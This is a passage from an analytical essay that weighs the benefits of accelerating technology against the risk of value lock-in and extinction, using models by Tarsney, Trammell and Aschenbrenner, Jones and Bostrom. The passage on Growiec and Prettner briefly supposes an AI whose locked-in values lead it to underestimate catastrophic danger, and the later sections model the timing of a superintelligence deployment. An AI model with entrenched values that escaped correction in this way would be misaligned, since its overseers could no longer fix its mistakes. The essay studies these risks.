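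Another defence is that the very best uses of matter and energy are over a thousand times better than nearly all the others people are likely to choose, so a society that does not aim at them achieves almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that differences in intensity may be large. But perceived brightness and loudness rise only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way.

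Even if the best uses are that much better, different groups might control different parts of space, and only some of them might aim at the best uses. The value of the whole would then depend on those groups' share, which could be anything from none to all. MacAskill and Assadi add that anyone unsure whether Dichotomy is true should average over the possibilities, and averaging a two-humped distribution with a smooth one puts probability back in the middle. They acknowledge that if the best futures are far better on the theories that support Dichotomy, those theories might dominate the average. They answer that, by the same reasoning, ever more extreme theories would dominate, until expected value was no longer defined.

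Defenders of Maxipok still have some good replies. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, which one counterexample does not refute. To replace it, a critic needs a rule that works better in practice. Governments might agree not to end the world even if they could never agree on the right values. A defender could also accept that futures vary continuously in value, but claim that most lock-ins of bad values would destroy more than 90 per cent of the value the future would otherwise have had. Nearly all the important lock-ins would then already count as existential catastrophes. And if space is divided among a vast number of groups, their differences may average out, so that the main thing anyone can affect is whether we survive until that division.

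This dispute matters less to the choice about acceleration than it might seem. For a million-year future, the break-even probability is 1 in a million with λ at 1, and 20 in a million with λ at 0.05, as in the world-government example. Even at the higher figure, the policy that raises lock-in risk by 1 in 1,000 exceeds the break-even probability by a factor of 50, though maxipok would not count a loss of that size.

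### Which future to compare it with

Since the loss fraction compares a lock-in with what would otherwise have happened, it depends on how good that alternative would have been:

λ = 1 − (value with the lock-in ÷ expected value without it)

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that the future might be poor even without a lock-in. They call a future "mostly great" if it achieves more than half the value of a best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They doubt that peace, freedom and abundance would be enough to meet this standard. A happy and prosperous society might mistreat digital minds, or give them so many votes that human values disappear. It might also choose the wrong balance between the number of lives and their quality. Filling space with blissful machines would be the right choice under some views of wellbeing but would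 lose almost everything that matters under others, and no option is safe under all of them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate how such mistakes combine by treating the future's value as the product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the expected product is only about 0.03. A future better than 99.9 per cent of the rest has a value of about 0.48. The five factors and uniform distribution are only illustrative, but the conclusion depends on multiplying the factors. If strength in one respect could make up for weakness in another, good futures would be much easier to reach.

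Under the product model, locking in just one factor can change the expected value of the whole future. Suppose a regime fixes the treatment of digital minds, for example, at 0.25 and leaves the other factors open. That factor would otherwise have averaged 0.5, so the regime halves the expected value of the future, however the other four turn out. Fixing it at 0.9 instead would raise the expected value by 80 per cent.

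In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) puts the chance of surviving this century above 80 per cent and guesses that a surviving civilisation would achieve less than 10 per cent of what is feasible. If the expected value without a lock-in is 10 per cent, a regime that achieves 8 per cent has a λ of 0.2, even though it loses 92 per cent of what was possible. A regime that achieves 20 per cent has a λ of −1, because it doubles the expected value of the future. On these numbers, a lock-in could be well worth having even if it were far from ideal.

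A low-value default future does not by itself favour acceleration. If the plateau is only a tenth as high as it could be, an extra year on it is worth a tenth as much, and so is everything a lock-in would destroy, so the ratio between them stays the same. The baseline also has to be the average over possible futures. If the 10 per cent average comes from a one in ten chance of a near-best future and a nine in ten chance of a nearly worthless one, a lock-in that guarantees 8 per cent is better than the typical outcome but still loses a fifth of the expected value.

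λ may be lower than it looks. MacAskill points out that a world which narrowly escapes extinction is more likely than most to be badly coordinated or vulnerable in other ways, so saving it may achieve less than we would hope. The same probably applies to lock-in, because worlds in which a year's acceleration is enough to bring about tyranny are likely to have had poor prospects anyway.

However, counting a good lock-in as a gain can have the uncomfortable implication of favouring permanent power for one ruler. If handing over that power had a 15 per cent chance of producing a near-best future and otherwise produced nothing, its expected value would beat a default of 10 per cent. In the discussion thread, a participant asked Moorhouse whether it was wise to aim at such a narrow target when people could steadily improve the society they have. Moorhouse gave centralising power and hoping its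 holder decides well as an example of a strategy that might raise the chance of a great future and do harm otherwise. He thought that aiming for the best futures and improving ordinary ones would usually recommend similar things, including avoiding concentrations of power. He also allowed that the plan with the highest expected value may not be the right one.

### Lock-ins that end

Now suppose that a regime stops all progress for D years and then collapses, and civilisation carries on from where it was. If the end date is fixed, this amounts to a delay of D years, which costs D years on the final plateau. An advancement of one year gains one such year. The height of the plateau cancels, and so does the length of the future:

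break-even probability = 1/D

The break-even increase in the probability of lock-in is 1 percentage point for a regime that lasts a century and 0.1 percentage points for one that lasts a millennium. The policy in the original example raises the probability by 0.1 percentage points, so it breaks even if the lock-in would last a thousand years. If the regime would fall after a century, the year of progress is worth ten times the expected loss.

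In this calculation, life under the regime has negligible value compared with life on the plateau. A regime that allowed progress at half speed would cause only about half the loss, and one that inflicted suffering on the scale of a settled galaxy would cause a greater loss. If the end date depends on progress, the delay also postpones the end, so the years under the regime are extra years, good or bad depending on what life is like in them.

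More importantly, some temporary regimes might not stay temporary. MacAskill and Assadi's dictator began with only ten years. Suppose a regime expected to last ten years has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming permanent and destroying half the value of a million-year future. The first ten years account for a loss of ten years' worth of value, and the chance of permanence adds an expected loss of 500 years' worth. The break-even probability drops from 10 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, and nearly all of the expected loss comes from the unlikely case in which the regime becomes permanent.

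### Tarsney's model of fading effects

A fixed D is artificial because nobody knows in advance when a regime will fall. Tarsney gives a more general treatment in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future, which Tarsney takes to begin a thousand years from now. He worries that our influence might fade faster than the stakes grow.

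He compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would yield about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on pandemic risks would slightly raise the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years. Later events could make that success irrelevant. Another catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the research saved, or a new intelligent species might have replaced it if it had died. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events" and assumes that they happen at a constant average rate of r per year. After the first one, the original choice makes no further difference. The probability that none has happened by time t is

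e^(−rt)

so r works like the discount rate that most authors in this debate reject, although it has nothing to do with caring less about later people.

If humanity stays in the solar system and the value of each year is constant, the expected value of the research is

p × ve × ∫e^(−rt)dt

where p is the change in the probability of survival and ve is the value of a year on Earth. If humanity spreads into space, a term for the number of settled stars joins ve and grows roughly with the cube of time. Tarsney chooses cautious numbers. He supposes that all the work humanity could do in a thousand years would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, which makes the share bought by $1 million just 2 in 100 trillion. Settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light, and an average star supports 300 million people.

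With space settlement, the research beats the health programmes if r, the rate of nullifying events, is below about 0.000135 per year, or one every 7,400 years. Without settlement, r has to be below 0.000000012 per year, or one every 83 million years. Tarsney finds the first condition plausible but uncertain and the second extremely demanding. But the second threshold depends heavily on his cautious assumptions. It would rise to about 0.006 per year if $1 million raised the chance of survival by 1 in 10 billion and the solar system came to support a hundred times as much value as today.

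These thresholds tell us when a safety project beats a health project. To compare lock-in with acceleration, the model needs extending, since Tarsney leaves speed-ups out of it. Suppose that a lock-in starts soon and destroys a share λ of each year's value until a nullifying event, and that the lead from an advancement disappears at the same rate. Let W be the total value of the future with each year weighted by e^(−rt). The lock-in costs λW. The advancement makes each year better by the progress of the following δt, and integrating by parts gives a total gain of

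δt(rW − v0)

When today's value v0 is small enough to ignore, the result is

break-even probability ≈ rδt/λ

For an advancement of one year, this gives:

| Yearly rate of nullifying events | Average duration | Break-even if everything is lost (λ = 1) | Break-even if half is lost (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 years | 1% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 0.01% | 0.02% |
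| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 million years | 1 in a million | 2 in a million |

Space settlement does not change the break-even probability, although it moves Tarsney's own threshold by a factor of about ten thousand. It raises the value of the lead and the loss from lock-in in the same proportion. The break-even probability does depend on how long a lock-in would last compared with the lead. If other countries would have made the same discoveries within a few decades, the lead disappears much sooner than a durable regime would, and the break-even probability is lower than in the table.

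Tarsney suspects that changes to values and institutions fade faster than changes to survival. Later generations can undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if we fail. This is a reason to give acceleration more weight than ordinary political setbacks. The argument is weaker when applied to a regime designed to stop later generations from making or undoing reforms, though whether such a regime could last for millions of years is a separate question. MacAskill and Assadi think that a lasting lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

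Uncertainty about r weakens the optimist's case in the same way as uncertainty about τ, because a small chance that nullifying events are very rare can account for most of the average duration. Tarsney finds the same pattern when he compares the pandemic research with the health programmes. If space settlement has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and, if it does happen, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the rate is one event per million years or less, the research is worth at least 47 times as much as the health programmes.

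### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Many people will think something has gone wrong when a one in a million possibility decides the answer. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny probabilities of vast payoffs determine a choice, and Tarsney takes this objection seriously. He thinks most of the expected value of a typical longtermist project might come from a combination of assumptions with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less, though with more optimistic estimates that probability could be 10⁻⁸ or more.

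Acceleration can look just as bad. If a project gains a single day but risks losing half of a million-year future, the break-even probability of that loss is about 5 in a billion. A scientist deciding whether to publish a useful result could reasonably refuse to base the decision on such a small probability.

To test how far a choice depends on remote possibilities, Tarsney suggests cutting off the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to some probability, and seeing how much must be cut before the ranking changes. The original policy does rather well on this test. It raises the probability of lock-in from 5 to 5.1 per cent, so lock-in is possible with or without it. Cutting the worst 1 per cent from each option leaves a 4 per cent risk of lock-in without the policy and 4.1 per cent with it, and the ranking changes only after about the worst 5 per cent has been cut. A small change in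 a substantial risk is therefore not Pascalian in this sense, although a 0.1 per cent risk that came entirely from the policy would disappear with a much smaller cut. Someone who thinks lock-in is almost impossible even without the policy can still object that the choice is Pascalian.

The result also holds with smaller stakes. In an earlier example, nearly all of civilisation's expected length came from a 1 per cent chance that it lasts a billion years. If we drop that chance and assume that civilisation lasts ten thousand years, with half its value at stake, the break-even probability is 2 in 10,000, and the policy's probability is still five times that.

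Small risks can add up when everyone ignores them. If governments adopted a thousand policies, each adding an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of lock-in, the combined risk would be nearly 10 per cent. None of this shows that maximising expected value is right in extreme cases, and Tarsney reports no consensus on how to amend that rule. He favours letting people ignore small probabilities only within limits set by their uncertainty about the rest of the world. Under that amendment, he thinks reducing existential risk is probably still required when it has the highest expected value, though he calls the case borderline.

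### Not knowing which way the effect goes

The objection from cluelessness is more damaging to the choice about acceleration, because it puts the sign of Δp in doubt. An earlier AGI might arrive before anyone has agreed on safeguards, or before a would-be dictator is ready. Both stories sound plausible, as do many others. Tarsney quotes the philosopher G. E. Moore, who held in 1903 that it would be irrational to base a choice on forecasts reaching more than a few centuries ahead. Evidence on forecasting gives this some support. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of expert political predictions declined toward chance about five years out, though Tarsney notes that it remained significantly better than chance. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that looked more than a century ahead, so the direct evidence ends well before the period in dispute.

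One reply is that if we have no more reason to expect harm than benefit, the unknown effects add nothing to expected value, and even a slight reason to expect one over the other determines whether they count as good or bad. Tarsney makes a related point about whether civilisation's survival is good in expectation. He thinks it would be an improbable coincidence if the good and bad possibilities balanced almost exactly. But even if an expected value isn't zero, we may not know whether it is positive or negative.

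The reply also depends on precise probabilities, which Tarsney assumes and some philosophers reject. Suppose we know only that a year's acceleration changes the probability of lock-in by between −0.1 and +0.1 percentage points. With half of a million-year future at stake, the long-run effect lies anywhere between a gain of 500 years and a loss of 500 years. The one year that the policy gains for certain is too small to rule out a net loss, so expected value cannot determine whether to adopt it.

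A better reply is to look for actions that are easier to judge as raising or lowering the risk of lock-in. For example, a treaty that lapses unless governments renew it every ten years makes a permanent arrangement harder to establish, and we can judge this without predicting the politics of 2050. The treaty could still backfire, for instance if it collapsed at a bad moment and left one country in control. But its main effect is clear enough to be a reason for adopting it, whereas general acceleration has no similarly clear main effect on lock-in.

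## Economic models of growth and catastrophe

Several economists have modeled whether faster growth makes catastrophe more or less likely. Their models mostly deal with extinction, so they need some adapting to apply to lock-in. Much of the answer depends on whether the danger comes from living with a technology or from inventing it.

Those are the state risks and transition risks that Bostrom distinguishes. Suppose humanity needs 50 years to reach a safe level of technology and faces a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction in each of them. On the way it must also carry out five experiments, each with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. With these invented figures, doubling the pace has the following effect:

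| | Safety in 50 years | Safety in 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| State risk | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Transition risk | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Total risk | 9.5% | 7.3% |

The state risk roughly halves because people spend half as long in danger, but the transition risk stays the same because they carry out the same five experiments. An advancement of one year would remove one year of exposure, which would lower the risk by about 0.1 percentage points.

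### The hazard curve

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) was the first of these models to make a case for speed on grounds of safety. He later rebuilt it with the economist Philip Trammell, in a paper with the same title. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) plot the yearly danger of a man-made catastrophe, which they call the hazard rate, against time. The area under this curve is the cumulative risk X, and

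probability of survival = e^(−X)

The chance of long-term survival depends on X, the hazard rate added up over all future time. If X is 0.5, the chance is about 61 per cent, and if X is infinite, it is zero. A hazard rate that stays at 0.1 per cent a year for ever makes X infinite. Civilisation would then have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. Long-term survival is possible only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough to keep X finite.

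Now suppose the hazard rate h depends only on the level of technology, A. The faster people pass through a level, the less time they are exposed to its dangers:

X = ∫ h(A) ÷ (speed of progress at A) dA

If X is finite, any acceleration reduces it. Jumping ahead by a year removes a year-wide slice from the curve. If the danger rises after the jump, people alive at the time would have faced the same danger a year later anyway, though they might conclude that the jump had made the world less safe. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain, so a brief acceleration can't make it more likely, but can make it happen sooner, as in Ord's case of an endogenous end time. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that concern for the short term can still be a reason to slow down.

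The strongest long-term case for speed is that stagnation would trap humanity at a dangerous level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly danger might be much lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the advances in biology again, and enough such setbacks would presumably end in disaster. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, a blog post promoting his article *Securing posterity*, Aschenbrenner wrote that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

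A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that with growth, risk might rise very high before it falls. Suppose today's hazard rate is 1 in 100,000 a year, so that a stagnant civilisation would last 100,000 years on average. If the high-risk period had a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone, and survivors would last a million years, growth would give an expected 50,000 years, so stagnation would be better. But this objection is to growth itself, and has little bearing on bringing growth forward by a year, because a civilisation that doesn't start towards the high-risk period this year will start next year.

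The stagnation argument is harder to apply to lock-in. In an early draft, Aschenbrenner (2019) notes that his model does not cover an irreversible spread of global authoritarianism, so what follows is an inference. Faster progress would reduce the total risk of lock-in only if people eventually reached a level of technology at which lock-in became very unlikely. Better vaccines make pandemics less dangerous, but it is less clear what technology would do the same for lock-in, since an AI system that could defend a free society could probably also enforce a tyrant's rules. If people never reached such a level, an advancement would change only when lock-in happened and perhaps whose values were locked in.

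### Why richer societies buy more safety

The hazard curve by itself gives no reason to expect the danger to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply one by adding a planner, who decides each year what share x of potential output people consume. The rest pays for safety, or is output that people give up when the planner bans a dangerous technology. The hazard rate is

h = k × A^α × x^β

where k is a constant. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling the level of technology doubles the danger, but halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubles its potential output and consumes no more than before therefore halves its risk. The model requires β to be larger than α, because otherwise people could not reduce the danger without becoming steadily poorer.

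How much safety the planner chooses depends on η (written γ in these papers), which, as in the Ramsey rule, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If η is above 1, wellbeing approaches a ceiling. Rich people then gain very little from consuming another 1 per cent, but they would still lose everything in a catastrophe, so they give up more and more consumption for safety. The hazard rate rises while people are poor and falls once they are rich. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with a theory that pollution rises and then falls as countries develop.

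In this model, long-term survival is possible only if η is greater than 1. Below 1, the hazard rate settles at a constant level and catastrophe is eventually certain. At exactly 1, the hazard rate falls towards zero, but too slowly to keep X finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate of η from macroeconomics. The result holds at any discount rate, so their planner need not care much about the distant future.

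Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent today, which rises for about another 25 years before it falls. This gives about a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, and a one-year leap would raise it by roughly 0.065 points. These gains depend on today's hazard rate, which they chose to match an often-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. At that rate, as in the earlier example of a state risk, the benefit of skipping a year of danger outweighs the original policy's added risk of losing half the future to a lock-in. If the true hazard rate is 0.01 per cent, the policy loses five times as much as it saves.

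Acceleration has a second benefit in the model. If the planner expects faster growth later, the future becomes more valuable, so it is worth spending more on safety now.

Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft allows for a much bleaker outcome. In its model, danger grows with total consumption and shrinks with the production of safety goods. If consumption raises the danger much more strongly than safety goods lower it, catastrophe is certain even when nearly everyone works on safety, because diminishing returns to research stop the production of safety goods from keeping up. Aschenbrenner found this case "surprisingly possible" on sparse evidence, and found no good data on how much the world spends on safety. He set the case aside, partly because no policy could help if it were true.

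According to a forum summary of his *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument that humanity is passing through a temporary "time of perils". He objects that the 2020 model treats consumption as the source of danger, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. A society could consume less and still invent a lethal virus. The 2024 version makes the hazard rate depend directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this answers his objection. It does so only if giving up consumption still protects against the virus, as the formula assumes.

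Lock-in raises a further problem, which is again an inference from the model. The planner dies with everyone else in an extinction, but the people with power may benefit from a value lock-in. Greater wealth makes them value their own survival more, but it gives them no reason to pay for preventing the lock-in of values they already hold, and they might well spend the money on making those values permanent. The planner weighs the value of extra consumption against the hazard rate multiplied by the planner's own loss, so a planner who would lose nothing has no reason to reduce the hazard.

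People who would not hold power under lock-in still have a reason to prevent it. Citizens who no longer worry about food or medicine might care more about courts and elections, and in a democracy they could insist on stronger limits to power. So the effect of wealth on lock-in risk probably depends on who decides how to spend it. Some of the safety people buy could also make lock-in easier. Worldwide surveillance might stop terrorists from building a virus, and this would count as an improvement in the model even if the same system kept one government in power forever.

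### When policy is not optimal

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which acceleration does harm because safety measures improve on a fixed timetable. The hazard rate is A multiplied by x, where A is the level of technology and x falls as 1/(1 + t)² however fast technology advances. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is 13.5 per cent. If progress speeds up permanently, so that A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

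A modest advancement is less drastic but still harmful. In this example, moving technology forward by one year without changing the safety timetable raises cumulative risk from 2 to about 2.3, which lowers the chance of survival from 13.5 to about 10 per cent. This is the same concern as the earlier one about laws and norms failing to keep up, except that the outcome here is extinction rather than lock-in.

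Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that slower progress would be safer overall only if the policy failure were severe and lasting. They also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that actual policy on existential risk is far from optimal, even by ordinary cost-benefit standards. The two claims are compatible, because governments might spend too little on safety at every level of wealth and still spend more as they get richer.

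Shulman has a more fundamental criticism of the 2020 model. In comments quoted in a forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, he argues that fear of being conquered can drive spending on war and dangerous technology however rich people are. A planner who acts for the whole world never faces this problem. Two rival governments might build a weapon even if both would prefer a world without it, and doubling their incomes would not remove the fear. The problem seems at least as serious for lock-in, since each side may believe that losing the race means living permanently under the other's values.

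Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, include lock-in directly in their model. They suggest that the values of an AI powerful enough to transform the economy might become locked in before anyone realises that rising consumption increases existential risk. The AI might then underestimate the danger, and the shift towards safety might never happen. Lock-in here is a cause of the catastrophe rather than the catastrophe itself, because it would remove the ability to notice a mistake and change course, on which the Kuznets curve depends. In their April 2026 revision, they conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in AI safety.

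### Danger from new discoveries

If the danger comes from making discoveries, the effect of speed depends on whether making several at once is riskier. If doubling the pace of discovery doubles the yearly danger, people face twice the danger for half as long, and the total is unchanged. If overworked safety inspectors miss so much that the yearly danger quadruples, the total doubles. If the yearly danger rises by only half, the total falls by a quarter.

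Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the hazard rate as proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Without any policy response, acceleration raises total risk when ζ is above 1. If a planner is already buying safety and responds to the extra danger by buying more, a brief acceleration raises total risk only when ζ is above

1 + β/(η − 1)

When β is 2 and η is 1.5, this threshold is 5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that the model exaggerates the effect because it assumes that a single safety measure protects against any number of experiments. Testing wastewater for new diseases might work that way, but protective equipment does not, because every laboratory needs its own.

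If discoveries were the only danger, stopping them would be safest, but some state risk already exists. The latest version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". According to a passage from it quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest growth rate can be finite where faster discovery raises transition risk, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. Up to that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. A government cannot tell from either result whether the world's current growth is above or below that rate.

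The two kinds of risk also conflict when one dangerous technology would end the others. Suppose a superintelligent AI would protect people from pandemics and war, but has a probability D of causing a catastrophe when somebody first deploys it. Safety research reduces D by a proportion s each year, while people face a background risk of h. Waiting improves the chance of survival as long as a year of research removes more risk than a year of waiting adds. The best moment to deploy comes when

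D = h / (h + s)

If h is 0.1 per cent and s is 5 per cent, that happens when D has fallen to about 2 per cent. If D starts at 20 per cent, people should wait about 46 years. At the start of this period, deploying a year earlier would add almost a percentage point of risk and avoid a tenth of a point.

The formula can be adapted to a deployment that risks lock-in instead of extinction. If lock-in would destroy a fraction λ of the future's value, the acceptable probability becomes h/(λ(h + s)), or about 4 per cent when λ is one half. This threshold determines the best time to deploy for humanity as a whole, but a government that sees a 5 per cent chance each year of losing power to a rival might use that figure for h. By its own reckoning, it should then accept a 50 per cent risk, and it would deploy at once.

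### How much risk growth is worth

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks how much risk people should accept for the sake of growth. He aims to show which assumptions matter, not to settle whether to stop AI. The simplest model in his 2023 working paper uses invented figures, with each year of using advanced AI raising consumption by 10 per cent and carrying a 1 per cent chance of human extinction. The gain is ten times the risk, so in this model people should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6.

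How long the value of life takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on η. If η is 1, it rises so slowly that people should use the AI for 40 years, which multiplies their consumption by 55 and carries a one in three chance of extinction. If η is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total extinction risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should never start, because the ratio of gain to risk is then 5, which is below the initial value of life of 6.

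Jones's second model makes the risk a single gamble, taken when people adopt the AI. It gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| η | Growth of 10% a year | Immediate infinite consumption | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When η is 2 or 3, wellbeing from consumption has an upper limit, so even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. Extinction and ordinary deaths both take away years of life, so a lower death rate can offset a chance of extinction, and the limit on wellbeing from consumption doesn't apply to this gain.

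These percentages compare having AI with never having it, but a modest acceleration only brings AI forward. Under Jones's assumptions with η at 2, having AI now rather than in a year would justify about 0.2 percentage points of extra extinction risk, or 0.6 if AI also halves the death rate. The original policy's 0.1 points would be acceptable in either case, even if lock-in were as bad as extinction. This is because Jones discounts the future. If AI doesn't lower the death rate, the acceptable risk approaches zero as the discount rate does.

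This last result changes if AI also lengthens lives. When Jones lowers the discount rate and also lets AI halve the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent, because a lower death rate makes the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling life expectancy doubles the population and justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent. Both calculations assume a permanent improvement that people would otherwise never get. If the same medicine would have arrived a year later anyway, acceleration provides only one extra year of its benefits.

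Jones leaves out the possibility of making AI safer by waiting. Tom Houlden's extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, written for the effective altruism community, includes a choice of how long to pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind his original results. In the corrected version, pausing is optimal in certain cases.

Jones's model could miss a lock-in completely, though this too is an inference. People in the model care only about how much they consume and how long they live, so a tyranny that made its subjects rich and cured their diseases would count as a success. The obvious fix is to treat a lock-in as a fraction λ of an extinction. With λ at one half, a 10 per cent chance of lock-in counts as a 5 per cent chance of extinction, which is slightly above the acceptable risk in the model when growth is 10 per cent and η is 2. Choosing λ requires deciding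 how much freedom is worth to people who are already rich, and that can't be estimated from consumption data.

### Waiting to learn

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly an economy should adopt a technology when people learn about its dangers over time. They find that adoption should start slowly and then speed up. In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) add that if the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. A more powerful technology does more harm if it turns out badly, so learning about its dangers before adopting it is more valuable.

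Whether to adopt a risky technology now or wait depends largely on whether people can undo the harm. Jones summarises the result as a case for delay when the costs are somewhat irreversible. For example, a technology might have a 90 per cent chance of producing a benefit of 1 each year for a century, and a 10 per cent chance of doing harm of 5 each year instead. After one year everyone will know which it does, whether or not they have adopted it. If they can abandon it then, adopting now is worth 89.5 in expectation and waiting a year is worth 89.1. If they can't, adopting now is worth only 40, while waiting is still worth 89.1.

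Permanent lock-in is the extreme case of irreversible harm, so the argument for waiting should apply to it especially strongly, but only if people learn something useful while they wait. Testing an AI system for a year might reveal a dangerous fault, but it could not show how a government would behave once it no longer needed anyone's consent.

Acemoglu and Lensman's advice is also about adoption, which a regulator can slow without slowing research. A country could develop AGI but keep it out of the police and the army until it had agreed on safeguards. Private firms would tend to adopt the technology too fast, because they do not bear all the damage they cause. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a rule applying equally to every sector would help but would generally not be enough. For lock-in, the regulator may have the same incentive as the firms, because a government that expects to hold the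 resulting power does not bear the damage either. It could even use the regulations to keep the technology for itself.

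## Models that count only people alive today

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considers a ten-million-year delay, which no one alive today would survive. People who die before a great future begins don't benefit from it, so he concedes that speed matters more to those who care only about people now living.

More than twenty years later, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) worked out what that balance might look like. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to be able to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette.

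### Forty years against 1,400

The average person alive today can expect to live about another 40 years. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Suppose the only choice is between launching it now, with a probability x that everyone dies at once, and never launching it. Launching raises life expectancy if

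(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 97 per cent. More generally, let m0 and m1 be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 the quality of a year of life before and after. The condition becomes

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) ÷ (q1 × m0)

If life after the launch were also twice as good, the threshold would be 98.6 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives and left their quality unchanged, it would be 33 per cent.

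When a commenter took the 97 per cent figure as an acceptable risk, Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to that level. The model leaves out how people value extra years and who gets them. Bostrom also leaves the impersonal view to future work, which he warns "might never get done", and says that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

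### Waiting for safety while people die

A launch could also come later, after more safety research. Let p0 be the probability that launching today would kill everyone, and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. If people wait t years, their remaining life expectancy is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0t)) ÷ m0 + e^(−m0t) × (1 − p0e^(−rt)) ÷ m1

The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. Life expectancy is highest if people launch once the risk has fallen to

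(m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + r)

or at once if it is already lower.

Suppose the risk is 50 per cent today and falls by a tenth each year. Launching immediately gives a life expectancy of 700 years. The best choice is to wait 9.4 years, until the risk is about 19 per cent. A fifth of the people now alive would die during the wait, but average life expectancy would rise to about 910 years.

This is nearly the same rule as D = h/(h + s), which gave the best moment to deploy a dangerous AI when h was a 0.1 per cent yearly risk to civilisation. Here h is ordinary mortality, which the model sets at 2.5 per cent a year. If safety improves by a tenth each year, the acceptable risk at launch is about 1 per cent when h is the risk to civilisation and 19 per cent when h is ordinary mortality. Binder (2021) noticed the same difference in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. He was surprised by how easily a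 risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that it would be rational for selfish actors who value their own survival to accept more. Giving them better safety techniques might therefore not reduce existential risk, presumably because they would launch sooner.

Bostrom calculates the best delay for many combinations of initial risk and safety progress, and then adds complications one at a time:

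| Model | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years | No wait | 14.3 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| With 3% discounting and life twice as good after launch | No wait | 6.7 years | No wait | 27.1 years |
| As above, with diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

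Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If the risk halves every year, the optimal wait in the basic model is only 4.6 years, even with a starting risk of 80 per cent. If the risk never falls, waiting achieves nothing, and launching at once is optimal in the model even at a risk of 95 per cent.

Discounting here means pure time preference, ρ. It gives less weight to the centuries that a successful launch would add, but almost full weight to the years that a failed launch would take away, so people should wait longer before launching. When life after the launch would be much better than life now, discounting can instead favor launching earlier, because people want the improvement sooner.

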